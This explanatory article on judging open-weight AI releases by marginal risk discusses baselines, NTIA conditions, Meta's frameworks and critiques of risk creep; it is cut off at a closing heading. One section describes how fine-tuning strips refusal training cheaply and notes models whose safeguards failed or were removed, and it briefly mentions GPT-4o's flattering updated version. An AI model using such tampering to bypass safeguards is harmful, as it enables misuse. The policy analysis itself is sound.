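# Judging New Open-Weight AI Models Against Weakly Safeguarded Ones Already Available

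## What marginal risk means for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing one, a developer has to judge what harm other people could do with it, as do governments that oversee such releases. Many of them estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add to that from models people can already download. Many of those models have little safety training, or safety training that is easy to remove, so the estimated marginal risk is often very small. Researchers disagree about how far such an estimate should settle whether to release a model. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline, the state of the world against which the release is compared.

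### Weights, and what changes once they are public

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, plus a much shorter program that combines those numbers with whatever the user types. Training sets the numbers, which are called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model posts the file on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. People often call such models "open source", but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these releases leave out the training code and data.

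*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can access them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own hardware. Developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take down a model's page, which puts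 off casual users, but existing copies keep working.

### What safeguards can still do

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. How well they survive publication depends mostly on where they sit.

Some safeguards sit outside the model. A hosted chatbot usually runs alongside separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the host can monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Someone who runs a private copy can leave the screening programs off, and no host monitors their use.

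Other safeguards are built into the model's weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can remove that training by tampering, which means modifying the downloaded model so that its safeguards no longer work. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the desired behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can undo the leading refusal and "unlearning" methods within dozens of training steps. Developers of specially hardened methods often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but when other teams attack those methods, the best resist for several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

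The most durable safeguard is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training, which leaves later users much less to reactivate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. However, in one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper to read. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows how well it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

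Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate the worst case by retraining it for harmful abilities to see how dangerous others could make it. This test, called malicious fine-tuning, is rare. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open language-model families of 2025. Six mentioned some curation of training data for safety, none mentioned training against tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of a tampered model. Developers may have done safety work they did not report, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

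### Why tampering is often unnecessary

Even if a developer does all of this well, someone who wants an unrestricted model could try to break the new model's safeguards, though downloading a different model is usually easier.

People who want an open-weight model without safeguards often don't need to remove them, because someone else already has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential users into four levels, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to actors with resources like a developer's own. The levels interact, because once a skilled team strips the safeguards from a model and re-uploads it, an ordinary user only needs to download the result. Thousands of open text models now exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable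 their safeguards.

Sometimes a model's safeguards don't even need to be removed. The British and American government AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. Moonshot has since put the weights online. A model like this, with little safety training or with safeguards that are easy to remove, is weakly safeguarded.

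The case for comparison is that what an attacker can do depends on the most capable model they can get into an unrestricted state. If a weakly safeguarded model of nearly the same ability is already available to download, strong safeguards on the new model mainly change which model the attacker uses. This holds only if the alternative is comparable for the particular task and the attacker can run it. Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

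### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the choice of baseline

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline*

Absolute risk is the first term alone, with nothing subtracted. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* why developers prefer to estimate marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both absolute figures are unknown.

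Developers usually measure uplift, which is narrower than either. Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with doing it without that tool. An uplift study gives one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, then compares results. Estimating risk from uplift also requires knowing how many people will try and how much damage a successful attempt would do, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

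The subtraction gives a different result for each baseline. Five matter for open-weight models:

- No modern AI. The comparison group has search engines, books and ordinary software. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uplift means the gain over "public tools alone".
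- Models at a fixed date, for example everything available in 2023.
- Today's closed models, as people can actually use them, with their safeguards on and with whatever gaps those safeguards have.
- Today's open models, including versions without safeguards.
- The developer's own previous model.

The first two baselines are fixed, so later releases do not change them. The version without modern AI is also called "pre-AI". A moving baseline, sometimes called "post-AI", includes every AI model available at the time of the decision, open or closed. Nobody can test against every model, so in practice a developer picks a few as the comparison set. Alaga and Chen, among others, have written about the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline.

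An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A developer recruits 600 volunteers with no special training, divides them into six groups of 100, and gives everyone the same harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory task. All six groups have the internet, and five also have an AI model. One of those five has the new model with its safeguards removed. The developer has decided beforehand to treat a gain of ten or more successes as dangerous.

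| What the group can use | Successes out of 100 | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 4 | 26 |
| Best model available in 2023 | 7 | 23 |
| Today's best closed model, safeguards on | 12 | 18 |
| The developer's own previous model | 25 | 5 |
| Today's best weakly safeguarded open model | 29 | 1 |
| The new model, safeguards removed | 30 | – |

The new model looks dangerous compared with internet search, and on that comparison the developer should hold it back. But it adds only one success in a hundred over the weakly safeguarded open model, which is indistinguishable from chance with groups of this size. Both rows describe the same model, with the same absolute figure of 30.

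The table also hides a history. Something moved the world from 4 successes to 29, and it may have been a series of releases that each added very little. If every developer compares its model with the one before, 26 releases that add one success apiece lead from 4 to 30, and none of them ever comes near the limit of ten. In general the marginal risks of successive releases add up to the whole distance travelled:

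*(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀*

where R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the last. Risk creep is this build-up of risk from many releases, each of which adds only a little. A ratchet is a stronger claim about cause: each release changes the baseline so that a riskier or less safeguarded one becomes acceptable next, with no way back. Arithmetic alone guarantees neither. If every release truly adds nothing, the sum is zero.

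### Where the idea entered AI policy

Safety engineers in other industries compared new systems with existing ones long before AI developers did. In the debate over open-weight AI, the central text is the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. It appeared in February 2024, while the US Commerce Department was preparing a report on open models that the president had ordered; the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published that report in the same year and used marginal risk as its measure. The paper's 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, Meta and Hugging Face among them. They argued that people were talking past each other because they had never agreed on what a complete case about misuse would contain. They proposed six steps:

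1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have, and how exactly they would use the model.
2. Establish the existing risk, without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Show evidence of marginal risk: what open models add once one takes the existing risk and defences into account.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition, including with the help of AI.
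6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded it against these steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. A study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues had not compared the model's help with what anyone can find on the internet. Hazell's study of spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their victims) showed that language models write such emails cheaply, but did not test whether the emails get past mail services' filters. The exception was a study by Thiel and colleagues of child sexual abuse material. It found that under 1% of the material on the relevant forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, reviewed the legal and technical defences, and traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

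The "six of seven" finding supports the claim that hardly anyone had measured marginal risk by early 2024, but it gives no reason to think the risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues chose the seven studies themselves, did not require that a study had set out to measure marginal risk, and wrote that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed.

When the authors applied the six steps themselves, the results differed by type of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts make them of specific people and there were already real victims. The first judgement is now dated. It rested partly on the absence of any known case of attackers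 using open models in this way, and on the assumption that better models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 an open-weight model could complete a simulated attack on a network. The authors had expected such judgements to need revision as models improved. They also warned that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only the dangers that people have already thought of.

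That paper compared open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Its framework allowed other baselines, but open models already online were not the main one. They became more prominent later, as open models caught up. In February 2025 Microsoft published a safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards, and listed "currently available open-weights models" among its points of comparison. Meta's framework of the same month assessed risk by what a model would "uniquely enable". By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with a set of models that includes three open ones, DeepSeek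 R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The definition of marginal risk has widened along with the practice. In 2024 it meant the increase in risk over closed models or pre-existing technologies. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it means the increase over "existing models or other technologies", which includes every open model already released. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any such baseline.

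## The case for comparing with models already available

The case for comparing a new model with those already online is that withholding it prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with something else. A developer that keeps its own weights private can't delete the copies of other models that people already have. In the invented trial described earlier, the new model produced 30 successes, and a weakly safeguarded model that anyone could already download produced 29. If real attackers would switch to the available model, withholding the new one would prevent one success, and the other 29 would happen anyway.

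The same reasoning applies to safeguards. They cost developers money and make the model less useful to honest users, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses some legitimate ones. Meta acknowledged in its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that offensive and defensive security work are hard to separate. A security team looking for holes in its own company's network loses the model's help each time the model refuses, while an attacker can avoid the refusals by downloading a model with weaker safeguards once.

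Supporters of the comparison also want officials to treat open and closed models alike. Users can often bypass a closed model's safeguards with prompts, so closed models carry misuse risks too. If officials judged open models alone by their total risk, they would restrict them for risks that both kinds share, and people would lose benefits that only open models offer. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending anyone's records to a developer. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can train an open model on it.

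Companies and civil society groups made this case in 2024 in comments to the NTIA for its report on open models. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wrote that the risks of open models "do not exist in a vacuum". The data company Databricks argued that the benefits "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", even for the most capable models.

The strength of the argument depends on who is deciding. A single developer has to take other developers' releases as given, but a government can restrict many developers at once. Some of the harm that a company calls inevitable would therefore happen only because the government had allowed the other releases. But a government can mostly restrict only developers within its borders, and no government can recall weights that people have already copied. The argument is therefore strong for comparisons with models already in circulation, but much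 weaker for comparisons with models that other developers might release.

### The NTIA's three conditions

The NTIA published its report in July 2024. It covered large general-purpose models that could threaten security, and left out those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not. A danger that open and closed models pose equally does not count.
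2. The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. The risk comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already released.

The NTIA gave no formula, but since a risk has to pass all three comparisons, the strongest alternative decides the result:

*risk that counts = R(new model) − the largest of R(closed models), R(other technology) and R(open models already released)*

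In the invented trial, the strongest alternative was the weakly safeguarded open model, so only one success in a hundred counts. Without the condition about existing open models, the strongest alternative would be the best closed model, and 18 would count. When capable open models with few safeguards are available, that condition usually has the most effect on how many successes count.

The NTIA included this condition because nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a rule that restricts open models works best on models that are not yet out. An official considering such a rule therefore needs to know what future models would add. The agency noted that the condition matters most for policies that restrict weights, and that many policies do not. For example, if language models help people make dangerous objects, the government might restrict the physical materials. For that decision,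 it doesn't matter which model an attacker uses, and all 30 successes are relevant. The condition therefore helps officials judge how much restricting weights can achieve, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the situation is.

The agency warned that its approach does not mean that it is "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe systems already exist. People who cite the report in favour of a release can easily overlook this warning. The agency wanted governments and developers to manage the risks of both open and closed models, but it did not explain how a developer should weigh the warning against a marginal risk near zero. When a release adds no harm, the warning makes sense only if something besides added harm counts, such as doubt about whether the older model is an equal substitute, or the effect of one release on the next.

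The NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, which supporters of open release mention less often. If a new model adds little to what attackers can already do with existing open models, it may also add little for everyone else. A more generous licence or support for more languages can benefit users without helping attackers much, while the ability to run on cheaper hardware helps both. A developer that describes its model as a great advance for users but a negligible one for attackers has to show where the difference comes from.

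The NTIA cited 17 comments to show that the public broadly supported analysis of marginal risk. The commenters who named a baseline mostly chose closed models, search engines and other older technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, added smaller models, whose spread would be much harder to control. The comparison with large open models already online came mostly from the NTIA itself. Many commenters had therefore endorsed marginal risk analysis in general without endorsing the comparison that now matters most.

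### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It instead advised the federal government to monitor the risks by collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set for each risk, and acting when a model crosses one. It kept restriction as a later option that "should require significant evidence of risk". It argued that a ban in 2024 would have stopped researchers from learning about the models and so from producing the evidence needed for a good decision.

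As the agency itself admitted, the difficulty is timing. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results describe the baseline well but offer little support for claims about a future model. The evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when a restriction can achieve much less.

The NTIA's solution was to monitor closed models, which usually reach a new ability first, so testing them gives an early sign of what open models will later be able to do. The agency called the delay between the two the "policymaking runway" because it is the time a government has to respond. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the same report, collects commenters' estimates of its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half.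 Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to medicine, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, a developer of open image models, thought the delay was shrinking, since an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

Eight months is a short time in which to notice a dangerous ability, test it properly, agree on a response and put it into law. The NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. If the government doesn't act in time, the ability becomes part of the baseline, and the next open model that has it adds nothing new. Supporters of the comparison can accept this, since a restriction would achieve less by then. But waiting for evidence and using existing open models as the baseline work badly together, even though each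 is reasonable alone. A government that does both may find that by the time it has enough evidence to justify a restriction, the restriction is no longer useful.

A baseline set by small models also rises as those models improve. The NTIA compared large models with those under 10 billion parameters, but it also observed that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a number of tests.

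### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta has released open models since 2023 and has several times changed how it judges them. In its comment to the NTIA, it recommended comparing open models with "preexisting technologies" and closed models, but did not list open models already online.

When Meta tested Llama 3 in 2024, it used only the internet as a baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two studies. The hacking study recruited 62 volunteers from within Meta, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. Each first attempted a simulated attack with the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In the study of chemical and biological weapons, pairs of people with low or moderate skill spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to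 delivering it. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search and other tools. Experts scored the plans. Neither study found that Llama 3 gave people a significant advantage.

Web search is the weaker baseline, so passing a test against it is a stronger result. If a model adds nothing to web search, it also adds nothing to web search plus another AI model. Meta therefore didn't need an argument about substitutes to release Llama 3. But a model that adds nothing to existing AI models can still add a great deal to web search.

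A study of 62 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so finding no significant advantage doesn't rule out an advantage. The result also applies only to Llama 3. A developer whose newer model clearly beats web search can't repeat Meta's argument and must either hold the model back or change the comparison.

### A harm that needs "this particular model"

Meta changed the comparison about half a year later. In the *Frontier AI Framework* that Meta (2025) published in February, the control group in an uplift study has "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The framework deals with catastrophes from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta wrote "threat scenarios", such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network for much less than criminals charge for the service. It then sorted models into three levels:

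- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta stops development unless it can reduce the risk.
- High: the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. Meta does not release the model.
- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

Meta explained that a model uniquely enables a scenario if it "would not occur without this particular model". It also limited the whole framework to outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody can use existing tools to bring them about on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. Meta wanted to assess whether a model actually lets someone do harm, to avoid exaggerating its risk merely because it has a certain ability.

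On a literal reading, this wording makes Meta's verdict on its own model depend on what other companies have released. Suppose Meta trains a model that can carry out the corporate break-in:

| Test in the 2025 framework | No other model can do it | An equally capable open model is already online |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome net new? | Yes | No |
| Does the break-in require Meta's model? | Yes | No |
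| Does the model help people who already have other AI models? | A great deal | Hardly at all |
| Result | Meta stops development unless it can reduce the risk | Meta can release the model |

A supporter of the comparison would call both results correct. In the right-hand column, attackers can already carry out the break-in, so Meta would change nothing by withholding its model. Meta even allowed for dropping an outcome once it no longer met the criteria, so the framework could stop covering a catastrophe because another company's model had made it possible.

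The wording gives a stranger result if neither model is out yet. Suppose Meta and a rival finish equally dangerous models in the same month, and each expects the other to publish. Each can reason that the break-in would occur without its model. Both publish, and each prediction comes true because the other company reasoned the same way. If each had considered only the models already online that day, neither would have published. The framework's text supports either approach. The net-new criterion refers to what people can "currently" do, which suggests considering only the present, while "would not occur" suggests making a forecast.

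Courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Under a strict test of what would have happened anyway, neither person who started a fire is liable, because the house would have burned without theirs. In 1920, Minnesota's supreme court dealt with such a case by asking whether the defendant's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The comparison with AI models is closest when two developers release at about the same time. It is weaker when one model has been online for a year, because a later release is then like a fire that reaches a house already burned down.

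In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta's text doesn't settle either question, or specify whether the other model has to be one that attackers can get and use. A closed model that refuses the request and a downloadable one that complies are both "existing AI models", but only the downloadable one is much of a substitute.

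The high level might have closed part of this gap, since a model can reach it without being unique. But Meta defined that level by uplift over what people could do with other AI models they already had, so a second model with the same dangerous ability would probably have passed both tests. Meta also acknowledged that the science did not yet allow definitive numerical limits, so senior staff made the final assessment.

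### Meta's change of wording in 2026

In April 2026 Meta replaced this framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and dropped much of the wording that had made the comparison so strong. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. This is close to how the Minnesota court resolved the problem of the two fires.

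Meta also changed what counts as net new. An outcome now qualifies if people can't bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so the release of another capable model can no longer remove a catastrophe from the framework. Meta thus replaced a moving baseline with a fixed one for deciding which dangers to consider.

Some of the new limits for hacking apply regardless of what other models can do. Meta first gives a model simple security puzzles. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category within ten attempts, Meta tests it on realistic networks. Taking over even one corporate-scale network without triggering an alarm can put the model at the high level. When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, it also puts the model through malicious fine-tuning.

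Parts of the older approach remain. Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models, and it tests a "reference class" of comparable models and publishes the results for context. Unique enablement is still one way to reach the critical level. An assessor who relied mainly on uplift studies could still find that a model with many equals is not a material factor, while one who relied on the network tests would have to conclude that the same model is.

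The 2026 framework also made the consequences milder. Under the 2025 framework, Meta had to keep a model at the high level inside the company. Now Meta can release it if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. For open weights, Meta says it tests those safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. Attackers can easily remove refusal training, so this condition is demanding if Meta applies it strictly. Overall, the new framework is harder on a dangerous model when many comparable models are already available, but it also lets Meta release one that has no equal if the safeguards are sufficient.

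### The open letter and Meta's Muse models

The argument returned to public debate in July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories opposed "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that matter for AI innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that they also warned Washington against repeating the excessive restrictions that some had feared for open-source software in the 1980s. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI, which signed later.

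When the signatories compared open models with alternatives, the alternatives were closed models. In a passage Willison quotes, they wrote that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", because people can break into such models and misuse them. This corrects the common mistake of comparing an open model with an ideal closed model that never leaks and always refuses. But it doesn't show how much difference remains between open and closed models, and a claim about open models as a class can't settle whether a particular one is safe to release.

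The argument from availability best fits a ban on models that are already online. American companies that obey the law would stop using the Chinese models, but attackers would keep their copies. A decision about a model that only its developer has seen is different, because withholding it can still prevent whatever it would add.

In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a broader defence of open release in *The Future is for Everyone*. He called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the view that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. According to Fortune (2026), he also presented American open models as essential to competing with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This argument also relies on what is already available, but it concerns the benefits of release. People will use somebody's open model in any case, so an American developer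 that withholds its own mainly gives up influence. That supports releasing a good model, but not releasing one with weaker safeguards than the developer could manage.

Meta opened the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day and promised a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for Meta's releases and to review whether models meet them. Meta did not commit to opening all its models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

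Meta released the larger open model on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company defended the release by pointing to additional safety training, given because open weights carry their own risks, and by reporting that the model met the release thresholds of its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It did not claim that comparable open models already existed. The extra training is hard to explain if safeguards on an open model protect nobody, so Meta presumably expects at least some people to use the model unmodified. Meta did not state in the announcement whether the model met the thresholds without its safeguards, which is how a capable attacker would use it.

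Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, fewer than a third as many as the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Meta has optimised it to run on two linked Apple desktop computers. Even if Muse Spark Open can do nothing that Kimi K3 can't, it makes a capable model available to people who could not run Kimi K3 on their own machines. Comparing only what the two models can do would miss this difference.

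## The case for a baseline that does not move

Supporters of a fixed baseline hold each developer responsible for what its own model lets people do. They argue that one developer's recklessness doesn't make the same risk acceptable from another. They would judge Muse Spark Open by how much it adds to what people can do without AI, regardless of the earlier release of Kimi K3.

Supporters of a fixed baseline can accept that attackers are able to switch models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to look for substantial, not merely detectable, increases in risk over standard tools such as internet search. It rejects a comparison with every available model because models without sufficient safeguards have already spread widely. Supporters of a moving baseline draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, largely because they want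 to help developers decide whether to withhold a model, which depends on what withholding it would change. A limit on acceptable risk has to mean the same thing next year, and it won't if every careless release shifts the baseline.

### How other industries treat a careless competitor

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, reviews nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In these industries, government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

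These industries do compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a railway can't satisfy that principle by matching the worst signalling still in service. A similar rule for open-weight models would compare a new model's safeguards with the best ones in use.

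A fixed baseline is harder to defend when one developer's restraint really would change nothing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that mine had provided protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, much as Minnesota's court did with the two fires. If courts accepted the excuse, all five owners could use it, and none would have a legal reason to protect workers.

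The example is a better argument for a rule that binds all five owners than for restraint by one of them. Liability protects workers because it changes how the owners act as a group. A developer that withholds a model while four others publish theirs is in the same position as one careful owner among the five.

### Krueger's virus laboratory

David Krueger, an AI professor and safety researcher who founded the advocacy group Evitable, wants to abandon marginal risk altogether. In *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on his blog and the forum LessWrong, online by April 2026, he describes a laboratory that does research that can make viruses more dangerous. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. The laboratory then learns that another one is just as badly secured. Krueger writes that this would "obviously not" make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

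A supporter of marginal risk can agree with that answer. One laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and the two together have about a 21% chance if their accidents are independent. The second laboratory nearly doubles the risk, so its marginal risk is large. But an attacker who already has one unrestricted model may gain very little from a second. The laboratory comparison therefore fits accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, better than misuse, where one model can replace another.

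Biologists also consider marginal risk more often than Krueger's example suggests. According to Williams and colleagues, people in biosecurity research occasionally argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone outside the laboratory can check the argument.

Krueger's next objection, which also applies to misuse, is that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Suppose no other AI models existed in the invented trial, where internet search alone gave 4 successes and the developer treated a gain of ten as dangerous. A developer with a model that gives 30 successes could first publish weaker versions that give 13 and 22. Compared with what was already available, the three releases would show gains of 9, 9 and 8,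 so each would pass. Measured against search alone, the second version would fail, with a gain of 18.

Krueger suggests one could limit how fast a developer may add risk, though he had not seen anyone propose it. Such a limit would have to cover all developers together, because if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%.

### The commenters' corrections

One of the post's arguments was refuted in the discussion below it. Krueger had reasoned that because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. By this reasoning, if the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a third or a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

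A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe enough. With *n* developers, the risk of catastrophe is the chance that at least one succeeds, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first to succeed has failed at safety:

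*risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

| Number of developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds one thirty-first of the total, whereas Krueger's method would have given a third. Krueger agreed that the analysis was too naive and said he would edit the post. He correctly noted that his method is more accurate when the risks are small. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total. He added that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, which is another reason not to divide the total by the number of companies.

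The correction weakens Krueger's estimate but strengthens the case for a fixed baseline. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those reductions total less than 9 points, while the total risk is 89%, so more than 80 points appear in nobody's assessment. Against a baseline without advanced AI, each developer would have to account for the 72 points it would add on its own.

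Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, since developers believe they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticising how institutions had adopted the concept, not particular people's reasons. His criticism applies mainly to subtracting the risk from other developers' AI, which a baseline without AI does not do.

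### Alaga and Chen's two baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, keep the concept of marginal risk and examine the baselines developers measure it against. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers did not consistently specify whether the baseline was pre-AI, such as the technology of 2023, or post-AI, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

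Amazon's framework of February 2025 illustrates the problem. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". In the invented trial, the new model adds one success in a hundred if another company's open model counts as an existing tool, and 26 if it doesn't. A reader told only that the model had passed Amazon's test could not tell which figure Amazon meant.

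Microsoft was clearer because it named open-weight models among its points of comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes that choice, arguing that it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Alaga and Chen worry most that a shift towards post-AI baselines allows risk creep. Every assessment can be correct, but each leaves out the risk that earlier models added, so no developer compares the total risk with a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes up this concern and contrasts using such baselines with traditional risk management, which distinguishes the risk before a company applies its safeguards from the risk that remains afterwards, without considering other companies' products.

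Alaga and Chen make three recommendations:

1. Developers should make clear whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline.
2. They should be more transparent about risk factors.
3. They should prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first recommendation takes almost no effort. The third is much harder to follow for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw those that have already added to the total risk. They would need other ways to reduce it, such as helping software companies repair vulnerabilities before attackers use them. None of the recommendations requires developers to give up post-AI baselines. Alaga and Chen describe how risk could accumulate unnoticed, which is a reason to watch the total, but their review of company policies can't show how much has accumulated.

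### Anthropic's rule of 2023

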